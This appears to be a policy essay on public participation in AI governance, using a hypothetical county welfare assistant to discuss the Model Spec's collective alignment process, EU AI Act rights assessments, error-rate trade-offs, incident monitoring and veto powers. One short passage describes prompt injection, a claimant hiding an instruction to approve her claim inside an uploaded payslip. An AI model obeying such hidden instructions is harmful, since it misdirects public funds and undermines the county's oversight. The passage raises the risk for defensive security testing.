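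Company staff then decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, reproduces one of the changes. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one makes clear that a model may write political content for a broad audience on any subject, including a particular politician, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their characteristics. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes two ideas that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted political content tailored to its readers, but the company rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, but the company postponed this until it had done more research and product work.

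The decision on political content shows what specialists can add. Someone judging a single tailored letter can't see what ten million of them might do to an election. But OpenAI could have explained this to the participants and asked them again, as the organisers of a deliberative poll would have. It didn't check its final proposals with them either. It did publish the data and its reasons for rejecting popular ideas, so outsiders can at least argue with the result.

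Seven months later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained how the company revises the rules. Any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text. Changes regularly come from public feedback, as well as from problems that staff find, new policies and new products. The public can suggest rules but has no vote on them. OpenAI also released tests of whether its models follow the Spec and admitted that they don't yet do so fully. A public suggestion that changes a rule still has little effect if training fails to teach models to follow it.

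The Model Spec has hard rules that no customer can override and defaults that customers can change. If the model behind the county's assistant works the same way, the county can choose some of the assistant's behavior. Suppose a claimant tells the assistant that her boyfriend often stays overnight, which could reduce her benefit. The assistant could report this to a caseworker, warn her before she says more, or ignore it. A lawyer can say which of these the law allows. Claimants can say whether they would stop asking questions if the assistant reported them, and other taxpayers may care more about fraud. The county could put both groups on a panel of 20 residents, and the council could vote on the panel's draft rule.

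### Testing and release

Expert evaluators have to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because residents can't find this out through discussion. The county can only read the evaluators' reports and ask whether anyone had the power to block the release. But other safety tests benefit from the experience of people outside the laboratory. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 meeting of more than 45 AI specialists, who found too few safety benchmarks covering several languages and too few ways for the communities most affected by AI's harms to take part. It also cites research in which speech recognition software added racial comments and imaginary treatments to patients' medical records. An engineer might accept a fluent transcript that the patient would immediately recognise as false.

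François and colleagues also warn of weak defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material a model reads. A claimant could upload a payslip containing a hidden instruction to approve her claim. The county needs a security specialist to test for this.

It also needs to choose how cautious the assistant should be. Suppose that 12,000 of the 20,000 people who apply each year are eligible, and that the vendor tests two settings on a year of past claims:

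| Setting | Eligible people wrongly refused | Ineligible people wrongly approved | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 360 | 160 | 520 |
| Lenient | 120 | 560 | 680 |

An engineer who wanted the fewest mistakes would choose the strict setting, which wrongly refuses 240 more people than the lenient one but wrongly pays 400 fewer. If a wrongful refusal is n times as bad as a wrongful payment, the lenient setting is better when n is above about 1.7 (400 ÷ 240). Testing can't determine n. A family that lost its flat while waiting for an appeal can describe the harm a refusal can do, and the council can then choose a setting on behalf of all residents.

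If the council prefers the lenient setting, it can set a release condition in advance. For three months, the assistant would make recommendations that caseworkers never see, and experienced staff would check them. The council would approve the assistant only if it recommended refusing no more than 1.5% of eligible claimants.

### Use in a particular service

A developer releases a model once, but thousands of organisations may then use it for different jobs. The EU's AI Act therefore gives some of these organisations, which it calls deployers, a duty of their own. Before using an AI system for certain sensitive purposes, such as deciding who gets public benefits, they must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* gives the legal text. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, but not AI that helps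 run critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The assessment must describe:

1. how the deployer will use the system
2. for how long and how often
3. which groups of people it is likely to affect
4. what harm it could do to them
5. how humans will oversee it
6. what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

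The deployer must send the completed assessment to the national authority that supervises AI products, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* sets out. If the deployer has already answered some of the questions in a data protection assessment, it only needs to add what is missing.

Deployers must comply from 2 December 2027, rather than August 2026 as originally planned. The AI Office has drafted a template with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, explains that the template turns the Act's list into questions and comes with guidance on who must answer them and when. The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and update their answers if something important changes.

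The Act doesn't require a deployer to consult anyone the system will affect. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the assessment, notes that an introductory passage in the Act suggests involving stakeholders, but such passages create no duties. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) calls for active participation and criticises the duty's limited scope and weak procedural safeguards. ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to consult the public meaningfully while developing the template.

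The Commission's consultation partly meets that request. The Commission has also invited volunteers to test the draft on real systems, but only deployers can take part. A welfare office, for example, can report whether a question is clear and how long it takes to answer, but it is poorly placed to notice when its answer leaves out something every claimant knows.

Popular support isn't enough to settle these assessments. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, distinguishes between whether an AI system fits the values of the groups around it and whether it respects the rights of the people it affects. Even if 90% of the county's residents would accept an assistant that worked badly for Roma claimants, the county would have no right to discriminate against those claimants. Claimants should therefore supply evidence of harm, and lawyers should judge whether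 that harm violates anyone's rights.

In its first draft, the county answers the sixth question by saying that claimants can complain on its website. A woman who once lost her benefits points out that she couldn't pay her phone bill that month and had no internet access, so the county adds a desk in the public library. The council remains responsible for the assessment and can't blame the claimants it consulted if the assistant discriminates.

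### Monitoring and incidents

Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). But somebody has to notice an incident first, and the person it harms may not know that an AI system was involved.

Caseworkers in one Dutch city use a program called Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare and recommends whether a person is eligible. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied it with four city employees, two people from civil society groups and two from the municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between residents and the city. They used a method from industrial safety called System-Theoretic Process Analysis:

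1. Name the losses to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone benefits.
2. Map who and what controls the system, from the software up to national politicians, and what information they get back.
3. Find actions that could be unsafe, such as a caseworker approving a wrong recommendation.
4. Work out how these actions could lead to a loss.

Engineers usually do this analysis with insiders. Here, six of the eight participants marked up copies of a map in two three-hour workshops, and the researchers used their additions to complete the analysis. Someone from the ombudsman's office suggested that Avola might check claims against out-of-date personal records. A legal adviser from a civil society group noted that the city's public register of algorithms stressed the caseworker's final say but couldn't show her working conditions. For instance, she might be short of time and have to write a justification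 whenever she disagreed with the program. Together, these points describe a plausible accident in which an old record leads to a wrong recommendation, a busy caseworker accepts it, and someone loses money she is entitled to.

The participants also wanted to know what the city's own rights assessment had found, since the register recorded only that there had been one. The researchers read it and found that the city did not track error rates and had described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached". If staff also handled complaints one at a time, they could easily miss a fault that affected many people.

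This was a small study of what could go wrong, and the researchers found no evidence that the city had violated anyone's rights. Neither claimants nor Avola's developers took part. Ombudsmen can speak for claimants to some extent, but they mostly meet people who complain, not those who give up. The ombudsman's staff added the least to the maps, because they were used to thinking about people rather than systems. One remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. An organiser might learn more from them by starting with a few real complaints and tracing each back through the system.

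The county should pool its complaints. With the lenient setting, the assistant wrongly recommends refusing 120 eligible people a year. Suppose caseworkers catch half of these mistakes, and one in ten of the remaining 60 people complains. Six complaints a year spread among 30 caseworkers look like isolated errors. If an ombudsman sees all six, and four involve the same out-of-date address list, the fault is much easier to spot.

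The county could hold a review every three months. Engineers would bring logs, and the ombudsman and local advice charities would bring anonymised cases. In an emergency, the engineer on duty could switch off the assistant's recommendations at once. A council committee would decide when to switch them back on, after hearing what had happened to the people affected.

### Withdrawal

One Dutch city's register lists 18 algorithmic systems in use and two that the city has retired. Engineers can tell when an old system has become insecure or too expensive to maintain, but its users know what they would lose if it were retired. For example, a cleaner who works nights may depend on an assistant that answers questions at two in the morning.

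Mushkani wants cities to treat AI systems like streets, which they commission, evaluate and periodically reconsider. His proposed rules for buying AI include clauses on updates and expiry dates. The county's contract could end after two years unless the council votes to renew it, following a technical review and a public hearing. The council could realistically decline to renew only if enough caseworkers could still assess claims without the assistant, so each caseworker might handle claims without it one day a month.

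The AI developer could also force a decision by retiring the model the assistant runs on. The vendor might switch to a newer model over a weekend without changing how the assistant looks. But the error rates the council relied on when approving the assistant would no longer apply, so the county should repeat its tests and update its rights assessment before the switch.

### Who should lead where the risk is highest?

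Sahoo and Chhawacharia want the public to have more power over riskier uses of AI. They propose hearings and public comments for low-risk uses, and citizen panels and workshops for medium-risk ones. For high-risk uses, stakeholder groups would share in the decision and could veto it. Their main reason is that affected communities have experience of harm that audits and simulations can't capture, yet governments usually give them only a symbolic role.

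Existing institutions tend to do the opposite. The EU lets its scientists issue formal alerts about the most capable models but gives its Advisory Forum no such power. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, and that consequential changes need more expert input. They have good reason to do this, because a mistake about a dangerous model could hurt people everywhere, and specialists may be the only ones who can see or understand the evidence in the time available.

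Part of the disagreement is about what "high risk" means. Sahoo and Chhawacharia's examples include automated political advertising and chatbots aimed at particular voters. The county's assistant is high-risk in a similar sense, because it could do serious harm to people whom the county can identify and invite to a meeting. The argument for a veto is strong here, because those people can look at the assistant's error rates and describe what a wrong refusal would do to them. The argument is weak for a model that can break into banks, because it threatens nearly everyone, which leaves no particular group to hold the veto, and because much of the evidence has to stay secret.

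Even in the first case, a veto can block good systems as well as harmful ones. If each group with a veto would block 50% of harmful systems and 10% of good ones, five groups deciding independently would block 97% of harmful systems, but also 41% of good ones. If the county's assistant is a good one, blocking it means thousands of people wait longer for money they need.

Somebody also has to choose the groups, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that they have no clear method for identifying a community's legitimate representatives. They also admit that their approach may overlook differences in power between groups. They have not yet tested their scoring system for incident severity on real governance failures. Their plan would take more than six years, starting with pilot projects in towns.

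A veto also can't give people something they want. OpenAI's participants asked for more tailored political content, which is close to what Sahoo and Chhawacharia most want to restrict. Under their framework, a campaign group could have blocked that content even if most of the public favoured it.

For the county, a power to delay would be better than a permanent veto. It could draw 15 people by lot from everyone who had claimed benefits in the past three years, and let a two-thirds majority of them suspend the assistant for 60 days. The council could end the suspension early only by a public vote, with written reasons. An independent engineer could also suspend the assistant over a technical fault without asking the claimants. The council could still go back to using a bad system after the 60 days, but it would have to defend that decision to the people whose claims the assistant had refused.
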